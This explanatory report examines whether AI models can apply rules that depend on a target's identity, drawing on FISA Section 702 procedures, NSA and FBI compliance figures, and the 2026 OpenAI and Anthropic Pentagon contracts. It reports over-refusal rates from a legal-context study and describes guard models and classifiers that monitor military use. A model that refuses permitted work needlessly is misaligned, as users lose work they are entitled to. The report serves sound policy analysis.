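# Can AI models reliably follow rules that depend on who the target is?

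## What is a rule that depends on the target?

A target-dependent constraint is a rule that forbids or limits an action against some people and allows the same action against others. Suppose an intelligence analyst twice asks a language model, an AI system that answers written requests, to "compile this person's movements over the last month". The first request is about a US citizen, and the second is about a foreign official who lives abroad. The analyst works under a rule that forbids only the first. A model that follows the rule will decline the first request and carry out the second, even though the wording, the analyst and the work are the same.

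For decades, US intelligence agencies have been subject to rules that depend on the target, and in 2026 similar limits entered contracts for military use of AI models. The best-documented example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let agencies collect communications without a separate court order for each target, as long as the targets were foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), but court orders already issued under it stay in force until they expire. On November 20, Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that Congress had still not renewed it and that collection could continue until March 17, 2027. The repeal did not change FISA's definition of who counts as American.

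### The target, the user and everyone else

The target is the person, group or place that a requested action would affect, and the user is whoever makes the request. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 language models respond to requests that would shift power between the user and someone else. It put the target's nationality in the request itself and the user's country in a separate block of background information. A model can easily attend to the user when the rule depends on the target. In the analyst's case, the model should refuse a request about an American whether it comes from another American or a foreign contractor.

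The target may be someone other than the person named in the request. An agency could collect a foreigner's messages in order to read what his American cousin writes to him. Intelligence lawyers call this reverse targeting, and the government explainer *Targeting Under FISA Section 702* points out that Section 702 prohibits it. The rule depends on whom the agency is really after, which makes it awkward for a model to apply, because the model sees the request but usually has to guess the purpose.

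Surveillance can also collect information about people who aren't targets. A month's record of the foreign official's movements will include whoever he had lunch with, and one of them may be an American. When this happens with communications, the agencies call it incidental collection. Another government explainer, *Incidental Collection in a Targeted Intelligence Program*, gives the examples of an American consultant who doesn't know that his foreign client deals in weapons components, and a US company that a foreign hacker under surveillance breaks into. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organization, objects to the word "incidental" because the government often knows in advance that it will probably sweep up Americans' communications. Both descriptions can be true, because it is foreseeable that surveillance will pick up people like the consultant even though nobody targets them.

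A rule about targets does not determine how to treat these bystanders. The agencies follow separate rules, called minimization procedures, that limit how they keep, use and share information they have picked up about Americans. One measure is masking, in which an analyst replaces a person's name in a report with "a U.S. person." A list of forbidden targets will not make a model do this, so a developer who wants that behavior has to give the model a second rule.

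### Nationality, jurisdiction and protected status

The analyst's rule depends on the target's nationality. Americans keep their privacy protections wherever they are, according to *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview*, a public guide from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. An analyst therefore can't tell from a foreign address alone whether a target has those protections.

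Jurisdiction is a matter of where the target is and whose law applies there. Under Section 702, it is a separate test. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* (2023) bars agencies from intentionally targeting anyone "known at the time of acquisition to be located in the United States", whatever their nationality, and a separate clause bars them from targeting Americans abroad. Agencies may therefore target only foreigners abroad, and only those they expect to have foreign intelligence of an approved kind. If the official flies to New York for a conference, collection under Section 702 has to stop, even though nothing about him has changed except his location. The right answer for the same person can therefore change within days.

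Protected status covers children, civilians and places such as hospitals, and it depends little on nationality. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, prohibits any help with child abuse material, and applying that ban can require judging whether someone is a child. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a hospital can lose its protection if soldiers attack from it. In these wartime cases, status depends on conduct as well as identity, so correctly identifying a building as a hospital may not be enough to establish that it is protected.

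### Who counts as a U.S. person

Even nationality, which sounds like the simplest of these attributes, turns out to be a legal category with some surprising members. The definition in 50 U.S.C. 1801(i), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reproduces in full in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), covers:

- a citizen of the United States;
- an alien with lawful permanent residence, that is, a green-card holder;
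- an unincorporated association, such as a club or a campaign group, if citizens or permanent residents make up "a substantial number" of its members;
- a corporation incorporated in the United States.

Corporations and associations that are themselves foreign powers, such as an arm of a foreign government, fall outside it.

Two neighbors in Chicago might both come from Lagos, have the surname Adeyemi and write home in Yoruba. If one has a green card and the other a student visa, only the first is a U.S. person, and their names, language and addresses won't show the difference. Section 702 would protect the student too, but only because he is in the United States. A teacher from Ohio who has lived in Lyon for twenty years and writes only in French is still a U.S. person. So is a software firm incorporated in Delaware whose private owners and staff are all in Singapore. Congress didn't specify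 how many members of an association count as "a substantial number", so an online group with members in thirty countries might or might not be a U.S. person.

Records such as birth certificates, immigration files, and company register entries settle these cases. A model that has only an email address and a few messages has to guess what the relevant record contains, though its guess may be good.

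Other laws define these terms differently. FISA itself contains a narrower definition, limited to individuals, which ODNI notes and sets aside. The definition of "U.S. person" in 31 C.F.R. 592.312 covers anyone in the United States, including the student on a visa, as well as the foreign branches of American companies. A provision in Title 22 of the U.S. Code defines "foreign person" to include Americans with a second citizenship, which makes a dual national both a foreign person and a United States person. Anyone who instructs a model not to track "U.S. persons" should say which definition they mean, because the phrase alone does not determine who is covered in the cases where a mistake is likely.

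### Three steps, each of which can fail

To follow the analyst's rule, a model has to recognize that the requested action is a kind the rule restricts, find out the target's status, and apply the rule to what it finds.

Recognizing the action is hard, since users seldom say that they are tracking someone. A user might paste in a table of someone's card payments for a month and ask the model to sort them by time and add the address of each shop, which would produce a record of that person's movements. Legal categories are also narrower than everyday ones. An agency may not target an American under Section 702, but it may search the messages it has already collected from foreigners for an American's name or phone number, if the search is likely to turn up foreign intelligence. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 7,724 search terms of this kind in 2025, according to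 ODNI. Searching is a different action from targeting and falls under a different rule, even when the person is the same.

These rules are unusual because whoever applies them must establish the target's status. An analyst often has only a phone number or email address, which the agencies call a selector, with no indication of the target's nationality. Congress allowed for this uncertainty in Section 702. Its limits concern people whom officials *intentionally* target and places where they *know* or *reasonably believe* those people to be, so an official can make an honest mistake about an American without breaching them. Anyone who writes such a rule for a model must also decide how much evidence is enough and what the model should assume when it has none.

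A model can misapply the rule even when it gets the first two steps right. It might correctly identify an American but comply because the user insists, or correctly identify the foreign official but refuse because the request resembles stalking. Exceptions also make the rule harder to apply. FISA allows agencies to target Americans if a court finds probable cause that they are agents of a foreign power, and ODNI estimates that 49 U.S. persons were targets under such orders in 2025. A model in that setting would need to know whether there is a court order, as well as the target's citizenship.

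As a hypothetical example, if a model gets each of the three steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will handle a protected target correctly about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If it establishes status correctly only 70% of the time, that falls to about 63%. Real errors will not be independent, and two mistakes may sometimes cancel out. Still, establishing status is probably the weakest step, because the fact the model needs is often missing from the information it has, and reading the request more skillfully does not supply it.

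A rule that forbids an action against anyone has no such step. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists mass surveillance among the harms that the company's models should never facilitate, and does not mention whose citizens are being watched. Section 702 likewise does not permit bulk collection, even of foreigners. To comply with such a rule, a model has to recognize the action and apply the rule, and a user gains nothing by lying about the target. People can still disagree about the action, since somebody has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass". A ban on tracking anyone would also stop the analyst from tracking the foreign official, which is the job the agency wants done.

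### How a model comes to refuse, and two ways of being wrong

A model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which does not teach it to refuse reliably. They then train it on example conversations in which the reply to a forbidden request is a polite no. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. A company that builds a product on the model can add rules in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. OpenAI trains its models to rank OpenAI's instructions first, those of the company building the product second and the user's third, so a user should not be able to talk the model out of a rule in the system prompt. Finally, a separate model, called a guard model, can check the request or the answer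 against a written policy and block it. Of these methods, the system prompt takes the least work to add or change a target-dependent rule.

Deciding whether an answer is a refusal takes some judgment. Martorell and colleagues count an answer as a refusal when it contains nothing of substance that would advance the user's goal. This includes answers that fail to engage with the request, but not partial help after a warning. Their human annotators agreed only moderately when they labeled a sample of answers (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also considers the reason, defining refusals as responses that decline a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. The reason matters for target-dependent rules. If researchers count outcomes alone, a model that declines because it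 misread the request scores the same as one that correctly identified the target as American.

A miss occurs when the model treats a protected target as unprotected, and so compiles the citizen's movements. A false alarm occurs when it treats an unprotected target as protected, and so refuses the request about the foreign official. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses every tracking request has no misses but doesn't distinguish between targets as the rule requires. A false alarm annoys the user, who notices at once and can complain, but the target harmed by a miss will usually never find out. Developers who rely on complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms.

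The two errors can require different detection methods. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a guard model, LlamaGuard-3, to detect harmful answers, but searches for stock refusal phrases to detect needless refusals. A guard model that looks for harm would not flag a needless refusal, because the refusal is safe text. Similarly, a guard that checks only for information about Americans will never detect that the model refused to work on the foreign official.

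False alarms may also rise for reasons unrelated to the target. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, with and without an opening line setting the scene in a supreme court. In French, that line raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 10% to 33% on prompts that seemed to concern harm, and from 35% to 62% on those that seemed to concern illegal acts. Qwen 3 stayed near zero either way, and larger models may not show the effect. But a system prompt that explains surveillance law to a model will be full of legal language, so a false-alarm rate measured without that prompt could be very inaccurate.

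## How do US intelligence agencies apply such a rule, and how often do they fail?

An analyst working under Section 702 starts in roughly the same position as a language model, with an email address, and has to work out who uses it. All targeting under Section 702 goes through the NSA, and NSA's *Section 702 Targeting Procedures* (2023) sets out the steps analysts follow, though the government blacked out many details before releasing it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, eleven federal judges who oversee surveillance under FISA, reviews the procedures every year. It approved a newer version in March 2025, so some details may have changed.

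### One target, from lead to removal

Suppose the NSA wants the messages of the foreign official from the earlier example, and another agency has passed on a report that mentions his email address. Before the NSA can start collecting from the account (the agencies call this "tasking" it), an analyst must determine that the official is a non-U.S. person reasonably believed to be outside the United States. This is called a foreignness determination.

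The report that supplied the address may mention where the target lives. Databases at the NSA and other agencies may hold records that place him abroad. The analyst can also check his location by a method the government has kept secret. The analyst judges all of this together, in what lawyers call a totality-of-the-circumstances test. One good source can be enough, and the public text gives no number for how sure the analyst must be.

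The analyst also needs a specific, factual reason to expect that the official has, receives or sends foreign intelligence in a category the court has approved. The four approved categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the international drug trade.

The analyst must then write down the reasoning. The entry in the tasking database has to cite the evidence that the official is abroad, for example by giving an intelligence report's number, and a reviewer confirms that the citation is there before approving the request. The analyst also names the foreign power and explains why this person is likely to have information about it. The citation lets someone reviewing the decision months later find the evidence and disagree with it. Justice Department lawyers check every NSA targeting decision this way, in reviews held about every two months.

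After collection starts, NSA analysts keep checking the official's messages for signs that he is in the United States, plans to travel there, or is a U.S. person after all. But they read messages according to intelligence priorities, so a clue in a low-priority account may go unread for some time.

If the official lands in New York, or turns out to have been born there, the NSA has to stop collecting from all of his accounts "without delay". It must decide whether to seek permission under another part of FISA, and it has five business days to report the incident to the Justice Department and ODNI.

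Whether the NSA must purge messages it has already collected depends on how the mistake happened. It purges anything it acquired by intentionally targeting a U.S. person, or by targeting someone it did not reasonably believe to be abroad. If it reasonably but wrongly believed the official was abroad while he was in New York, the targeting procedures don't require a purge. His messages from that time fall under the minimization procedures, which may allow the agency to keep some of them.

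The NSA may temporarily depart from the procedures to respond to an immediate threat to national security if there is no time to amend them. It must promptly tell its overseers, who tell the court. Even in an emergency, it must respect the limits that Congress wrote into the statute, including the bans on intentionally targeting Americans and people in the United States.

### The default when nobody knows

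The teacher from Ohio who has lived in Lyon for twenty years is a harder case than the official, because the NSA might have good evidence that she is in France but no information about her citizenship.

When the NSA has no specific information about a person's citizenship, its procedures require it to treat her as a non-U.S. person if it reasonably believes she is abroad or doesn't know where she is. It must stop doing so if it positively identifies her as a U.S. person or if the circumstances give it reason to believe she is one. The teacher writes only in French and never mentions Ohio, so the NSA would probably continue to treat her as a non-U.S. person. If it also has a foreign intelligence reason to target her, it can do so without breaking its rules.

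The presumption covers only nationality, so the NSA still needs a reasonable belief that its target is outside the United States. The analyst must cite evidence that the teacher is abroad, but the documentation rules don't require a separate citation to show that she is foreign.

The opposite presumption applies to people who have held green cards. The NSA must treat anyone known to have been a lawful permanent resident at any time as a U.S. person until it has a copy of a court order revoking that status or of the official form the person used to give it up. If the green-card holder in Chicago moves back to Lagos and never files the form, the NSA must keep treating him as a U.S. person.

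For everyone else, the default accepts missing some Americans to avoid mistaking foreigners for Americans. There is a sensible case for this, since most people outside the United States aren't Americans and the guess will usually be right. Few email accounts include proof of foreign citizenship, so an agency that had to find it would give up a large share of its legitimate targets. But the default can wrongly treat Americans abroad as foreigners if they leave few signs of being American.

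How well this default would work in a model depends on the setting. The NSA applies it alongside a separate finding that the person is abroad. In a model that sorts through American bank or phone records, where most people are U.S. persons, the same default would produce a miss in most cases where the model didn't know someone's status.

### What happens to the Americans in the data

Even if the agencies made no targeting mistakes, their databases would still contain Americans' messages, because foreigners write to Americans. ODNI's annual statistics include no estimate of how many Americans this incidental collection affects, but they do include counts of what the agencies later do with some of the information.

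Each agency has its own minimization procedures, which the court also reviews. These procedures limit how long the agency may keep messages that nobody has yet evaluated. At the CIA, for example, staff must apply the procedures to a file before they keep it longer or move it to a system that more people can use.

The rules on use and sharing depend partly on whom the information is about. Under FISA, information about a foreigner is foreign intelligence if it *relates to* a listed purpose, such as protecting the country against terrorism, but information about a U.S. person must be *necessary* to that purpose. In February 2025 the FISA court refused to approve collection on the drug trade because the NSA's and CIA's minimization and querying procedures did not spell out the stricter test for U.S. persons. It approved the collection in April, after the government had rewritten the procedures.

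A target-dependent rule therefore still applies long after the target is chosen. If one sentence in an intercepted email mentions a foreign minister and an American consultant, the analyst who writes it up must apply a different test to each.

The NSA usually masks American names in its reports. In its report on the official, it might write that he discussed a shipment with "a named U.S. company". A reader at another agency who wants the name has to ask for it. A designated NSA official may then reveal it if, for example, the name is needed to understand the intelligence and the reader needs to know it. The NSA can also name an American in the original report on certain grounds, such as consent, evidence of a crime, or the information already being public.

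The NSA unmasked 24,487 identities on request in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical US infrastructure. An "identity" can also be a company or an email address. The slower increase in NSA reports that named at least one US person from the start may be more significant. Those reports rose from 1,243 in 2023 to 2,000 in 2025, while reports with masked identities fell from 3,099 to 2,423.

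### Searching what the agencies already hold

Searches, which the agencies call queries, have their own rules. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid pulling in other material unnecessarily. This test applies whether the search term belongs to an American or a foreigner, but terms belonging to Americans require extra steps. NSA lawyers must approve a U.S. person's name or number before an analyst uses it to search the content of messages. At the FBI, the person searching must write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer.

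These rules matter because they govern the easiest lawful way to read an American's messages. Section 702's ban on reverse targeting depends on the agency's purpose when it chooses its target. If the NSA tasks the official's account to learn what the official is doing, it hasn't reverse-targeted his American cousin. An analyst can later search the collected messages for the cousin's name, as long as the search meets the query test. Critics call this a backdoor search because it lets the government read an American's messages without a warrant.

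The government replies that a search collects nothing new and can clear people as well as implicate them. In ODNI's example, a woman's name and travel patterns resemble a terrorist's, and a quick search shows that she is someone else. Both sides have a point, and they disagree mainly about whether the intrusion happens when the government collects a message or when somebody reads it. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines a court case about whether some of these searches need a warrant.

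Since 2024 the FBI has also been barred from searching the data solely to find evidence of an ordinary crime, except to meet its disclosure duties in litigation or to deal with a threat of death or serious injury. It ran 1,081 searches under the litigation exception in the year to November 2025, and looked at results from 245 of them.

| ODNI's counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
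| U.S.-person queries by the FBI (years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| U.S.-person search terms for message content (NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center) | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| U.S.-person identities that the NSA unmasked on request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

The number of targets grew by about 20% in 2025. The target count is a high estimate, because the agencies count two accounts as two targets until they learn that the same person uses both. The FBI received data on only about 3% of targets in 2025, because it can get data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations.

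### What the NSA's error rate measures

The Justice Department and ODNI assess compliance every six months. The newest assessment released by April 2026, ODNI's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025), covers June to November 2022, so the most recent public error rates are about four years old.

They are also very low. The NSA's targeting incident rate rose slightly in the 29th assessment but stayed below 0.2%. The calculation is simple:

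incident rate = targeting incidents in the period ÷ average number of facilities under collection

A facility is a phone number, an email account or something similar. The incidents include tasking an account without a proper basis, stopping too late, failing to document the reasons, and missing a deadline for notifying overseers. Most of the incidents in the 29th assessment did not involve Americans. The most common error in tasking accounts was failing to show that the target was likely to have foreign intelligence.

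The rate includes typing errors because it measures departures from the procedures. An analyst who mistypes a phone number starts surveillance of a line that nobody assessed, which counts as an error even if the line belongs to a foreigner abroad and no American is affected.

For the same reason, the error statistics may leave out reasonable mistakes. Suppose the NSA follows every step, presumes that the teacher in Lyon is French, and learns a year later that she is from Ohio. It has to stop targeting her and report what happened, but its original decision complied with the rules. ODNI describes the tasking errors that affected Americans as cases in which the government knew, or should have known, that a U.S. person used the account. The teacher's case would enter the statistics only if the NSA was then slow to stop targeting her.

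A low rate is therefore good evidence that analysts follow the procedures, but weaker evidence that they identify people correctly. The public figures don't include a miss rate, the share of protected people whom the NSA wrongly treated as unprotected. Calculating one would require knowing how many Americans the NSA mistook for foreigners without ever discovering the error.

The number of Americans targeted by mistake could be smaller or larger than the 350 or so you get by multiplying the rate, roughly 0.1%, by the 349,823 targets. The rate is a percentage of facilities, whose number is classified, and one target may use several. The incidents include missed deadlines as well as wrong people, and one misunderstanding can cause a great many of them. The rate is also from 2022, while the number of targets is from 2025.

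ODNI also publishes narrower figures. In the second half of 2022, errors in tasking accounts that U.S. persons used amounted to 0.0008% of facilities, or 8 per million, and delays in dropping such accounts amounted to 0.0013%. These are the most reassuring public figures, but they too exclude mistakes that were reasonable at the time.

Most of the tasking errors affecting Americans happened because an analyst misjudged the evidence, overlooked something or didn't do enough research. A quarter of the delays happened because an analyst who had seen signs that the target might be American kept researching the question, when the rules required the agency to stop collecting first. The procedures allow much more uncertainty before collection begins than afterwards, and a model would have to learn to apply both standards.

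Errors also cluster. The error rate reached 1% in the 20th assessment, mainly because one NSA office had misunderstood how to use a targeting tool. The rise in the 29th came mostly from another office that had misread part of the procedures. A model that misinterpreted the rule would repeat the mistake in every office that used it, so the error rate could rise sharply in a single month even after a long run of low rates.

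### The FBI's record

The FBI has had much more trouble, specifically with searches. Its staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The people they searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and donors to a congressional campaign. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

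These searches usually failed the test of purpose, because nothing linked the person to foreign intelligence. They need not have involved any confusion about who was American, since an agent who looks up a campaign donor knows that the donor is American. From 2018, the FBI was also legally required to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal cases. It never applied for one, and ODNI describes violations of this kind as a recurring problem. Congress replaced the requirement with the current ban in 2024.

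The FBI began to change its systems in 2021. Until then, its main search tools had included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so an agent could search intercepted messages by accident. The FBI made users opt in instead. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches, and made users write their own reason for a search instead of choosing one from a menu.

The number of searches then fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, and kept falling until 2024. This is probably the most encouraging fact in the record for anyone building constraints into software. The FBI also retrained its staff, so the new default doesn't explain the whole drop, but training alone could not have stopped agents from searching data that the system included by default.

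Public records for the second half of 2022 include a rare direct measurement of how well people label a target's status. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 50,018 FBI searches and found that 521 (1.04%) failed the test for a proper search, including 259 that concerned U.S. persons. In another 1,867 searches (3.73%), the search was proper but the user had mislabeled the search term's status.

Most of the labeling errors were false alarms. Users marked non-U.S. terms as American about 1,480 times, often because they applied the label to FBI case numbers, which don't identify anyone. They missed a U.S. person's term, marking it as foreign, in about 390 searches, or 0.78% of the total.

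These figures still don't give a miss rate, because ODNI doesn't state how many of the 50,018 searches were about U.S. persons. The users missed about 1.6% of those searches if there were 25,000 of them, and nearly 8% if there were only 5,000. These users were FBI staff, who often had a case file to consult.

The later figures may not be accurate. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, cites a March 2025 opinion in which the court disclosed that the FBI had been using a "filtering" tool to search Section 702 data outside the system of controls. Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024. The official count left out searches for Americans made with it, so the reported total of 5,518 for 2024 may be too low. Some of the official numbers are too high because the FBI counts every search in a batch as a U.S.-person search if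 even one of them is.

### After the lapse

The surveillance continued after the law lapsed on June 12, 2026, because the court had renewed its approval for another year in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). On the day of the lapse, McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that communications companies therefore still have to hand over messages, although some lawmakers feared the companies might challenge the orders in court.

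If Congress does nothing before the approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such orders covered an estimated 606 targets in 2025, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".

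In March 2026, the court approved another year of surveillance, but its opinion, which is still secret, appears to contain a serious rebuke. EPIC, a privacy organization that sued ODNI for the document on November 24, refers to "major compliance problems". VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026) relays a *WIRED* report that the court objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, justifications or records that the law requires.

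If that is right, the problem closely resembles the one the court had described a year earlier. The agencies would have more trouble recognizing that a new tool has performed an action the rule restricts than deciding who is American. An analyst who filters a list of messages may not think of it as a search, and the software that is supposed to log searches may not log it as one.

The government had 180 days to review the opinion for release, and Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the deadline passed in mid-September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff have pressed for the opinion's release, and Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, noted that it could be decisive when Congress next votes on Section 702. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke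 on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. Until the opinion is released, nobody outside the government can check how widespread the violations were.

### Do language models undermine minimization?

Faiza Patel, a lawyer who works on civil liberties and national security, argued in July 2026 that language models undermine minimization. Her claim is plausible, because masking removes a name but leaves the other details, and a model that can compare those details with travel records, news reports or purchased data may work out who "a U.S. person" is without anyone filing a request to unmask. The query rules have a similar gap. They add protections when someone searches for an American by name, number or other identifier, but an analyst could instead ask a model to summarize everything in the official's messages about a shipment,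 and receive a paragraph about the official's American cousin without having typed the cousin's name.

Minimization has also depended on the limits of human attention. When an agency holds more messages than its staff can read, most of the Americans in them keep some practical privacy, but they could lose it if the agency uses a model, which can read all the messages.

The government maintains that the procedures work. Its reviewers found no case in the second half of 2022 of FBI staff deliberately running an improper search or an NSA analyst deliberately breaking the rules on sharing Americans' information. They credit the NSA's low error rate to training, internal checks, and automated systems that alert staff when an account needs to be dropped. They also note that about 99% of the FBI searches they examined met the required standard, and that the failure rate had halved since the previous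 assessment. Congress has since written several of the FBI's reforms into law, and the Justice Department must now audit every U.S.-person search the FBI runs.

This is decent evidence about people following procedures. It doesn't adequately answer Patel, because it dates from 2022 and concerns searches that someone typed in and a system recorded. It also depends on how thoroughly reviewers check. Known FBI violations fell between March 2020 and February 2021, and ODNI attributes this partly to the pandemic, which led the Justice Department to suspend its reviews of FBI field offices.

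## What limits have AI developers agreed with the US military, and what do they rest on?

The NSA's targeting rules fill many pages, and analysts apply them with databases, reviewers and months of follow-up. The published parts of the limits that AI developers negotiated with the Pentagon in 2026 are a few sentences long. OpenAI plans to enforce its limits partly with software that checks how people use the model. That software would make some of the judgments that the NSA leaves to analysts and lawyers.

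### How Anthropic lost the work and OpenAI got it

Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading developer to run on the government's classified networks. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the dispute to January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days.

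Anthropic's chief executive refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that some mass surveillance of Americans is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a model can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this surveillance. The disagreement seems to have been practical as well, since EPIC cites a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to permit "collection and analysis of unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans".

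The next day, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had rushed.

Anthropic sued, and on August 27 a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal. A second designation, under a different statute, was still before another court. In September, Constantin reported that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic (*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

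### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published the first version of its contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. That version allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios' *Scoop* on the later amendment pointed out that "private information" would not have covered location and browsing data bought from brokers.

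After an outcry from users and tech workers, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their agreement on March 2. Under the first, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including with commercially acquired data.

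Suppose an Army analyst working under this clause asks a model to compile a month of someone's movements. To apply the word "intentionally", the model would need information about what the analyst is trying to find out. His intention is presumably the one that counts, because the clause limits how the Department uses the system. If he knows the person is a citizen but gives the model only a phone number, he breaks the clause and the model helps him do it. There is no violation if he honestly believes the person is foreign.

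If he asks for everyone a foreign official met in May and the answer includes an American consultant, the clause may not apply, because he wasn't looking for the consultant. A model could look for signs of his purpose, such as a run of follow-up questions about the consultant, but it would miss that pattern if he asked each question in a separate conversation.

The published text doesn't define "domestic". If the word refers to the target's location, the clause doesn't protect the teacher from Ohio who lives in Lyon, because she is a U.S. person abroad, and a model would need to know her location as well as her citizenship. The second sentence omits the word, which suggests that she is covered, but that sentence only states how the Department understands the first.

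"Nationals" adds a small group of people who aren't citizens, such as those born in American Samoa. "U.S. persons" is harder, because the laws the clause cites don't all protect the same people. FISA's definition leaves out the student in Chicago who has a visa, while courts have generally read the Fourth Amendment as protecting people like him. OpenAI would first have to decide whether the difference between him and his neighbor with a green card matters. If it does, a model would need his immigration record to tell them apart.

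The exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the NSA depends on who the user is, so a model can apply it without knowing anything about the target. OpenAI can also enforce it without a model, by not giving NSA staff accounts. The exclusion's boundaries are less clear. OpenAI reported that the Department had "affirmed" the exclusion, but the two sentences OpenAI published as new contract language don't include it. Poulson found that OpenAI had an active contract at the time with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, used to run both Cyber Command and the NSA.

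The exclusion also has the awkward side effect of keeping out the part of the Department with the most practice at establishing who is American. The remaining users don't work under the NSA's targeting procedures.

### Data that the government buys

The phrase "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" addresses the practice Amodei objected to. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* compiles reporting on it. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from phone apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency receives location data that covers phones in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

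In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history, and in June 2026 it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies interpret these rulings as covering only data they compel a company to produce, so they buy similar data without a warrant. The Pentagon doesn't count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance. A bill to restrict them passed the House in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. The purchases have legitimate uses, and Bang and Gallagher mention intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals.

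To apply OpenAI's clause, a model has to determine whose phones are in a dataset. Whether anyone paid for the data doesn't matter, because the clause also covers deliberate tracking by other means. A location record might contain only a device number, a place and a time. If all the records are from Ohio, it's safe to assume that most of the phones' owners are Americans, but a phone that moves between Lyon and Geneva could belong to someone of any nationality.

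The model would also have to decide whether a device number is "identifiable", another term the published text does not define. In practice, a device number often is identifiable, because a phone that spends every night at the same house probably belongs to someone who lives there.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" in the clause could mean following someone over time. On that reading, an analyst could ask which phones were at a certain mosque last Friday without breaching the clause, even if the answer listed a thousand Americans.

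### What the limits rest on

Law and contract bind the government, but they are mostly enforced after a breach. If the Department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the agreement, but the surveillance would already have happened. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, says the government will often be the only one interpreting the terms at the moment of use. She suspects that these deals are "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement outside the usual procurement rules. If so, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. If the government loosened the surveillance laws, OpenAI could point out that its contract refers to those laws as they stood when it signed.

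The other protections depend on software and staff. The military can use the model only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack. This includes classifiers, a kind of guard model, which OpenAI can update. The company has also promised not to supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI doesn't explain what they see or what they can stop.

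OpenAI argues that these layers together are enough. It says other developers reduced their technical safeguards for classified work and relied mainly on usage policies, while its own setup lets it check independently that nobody crosses a red line. Tillipman partly accepts this argument. She thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because it could stop a forbidden use while it is happening.

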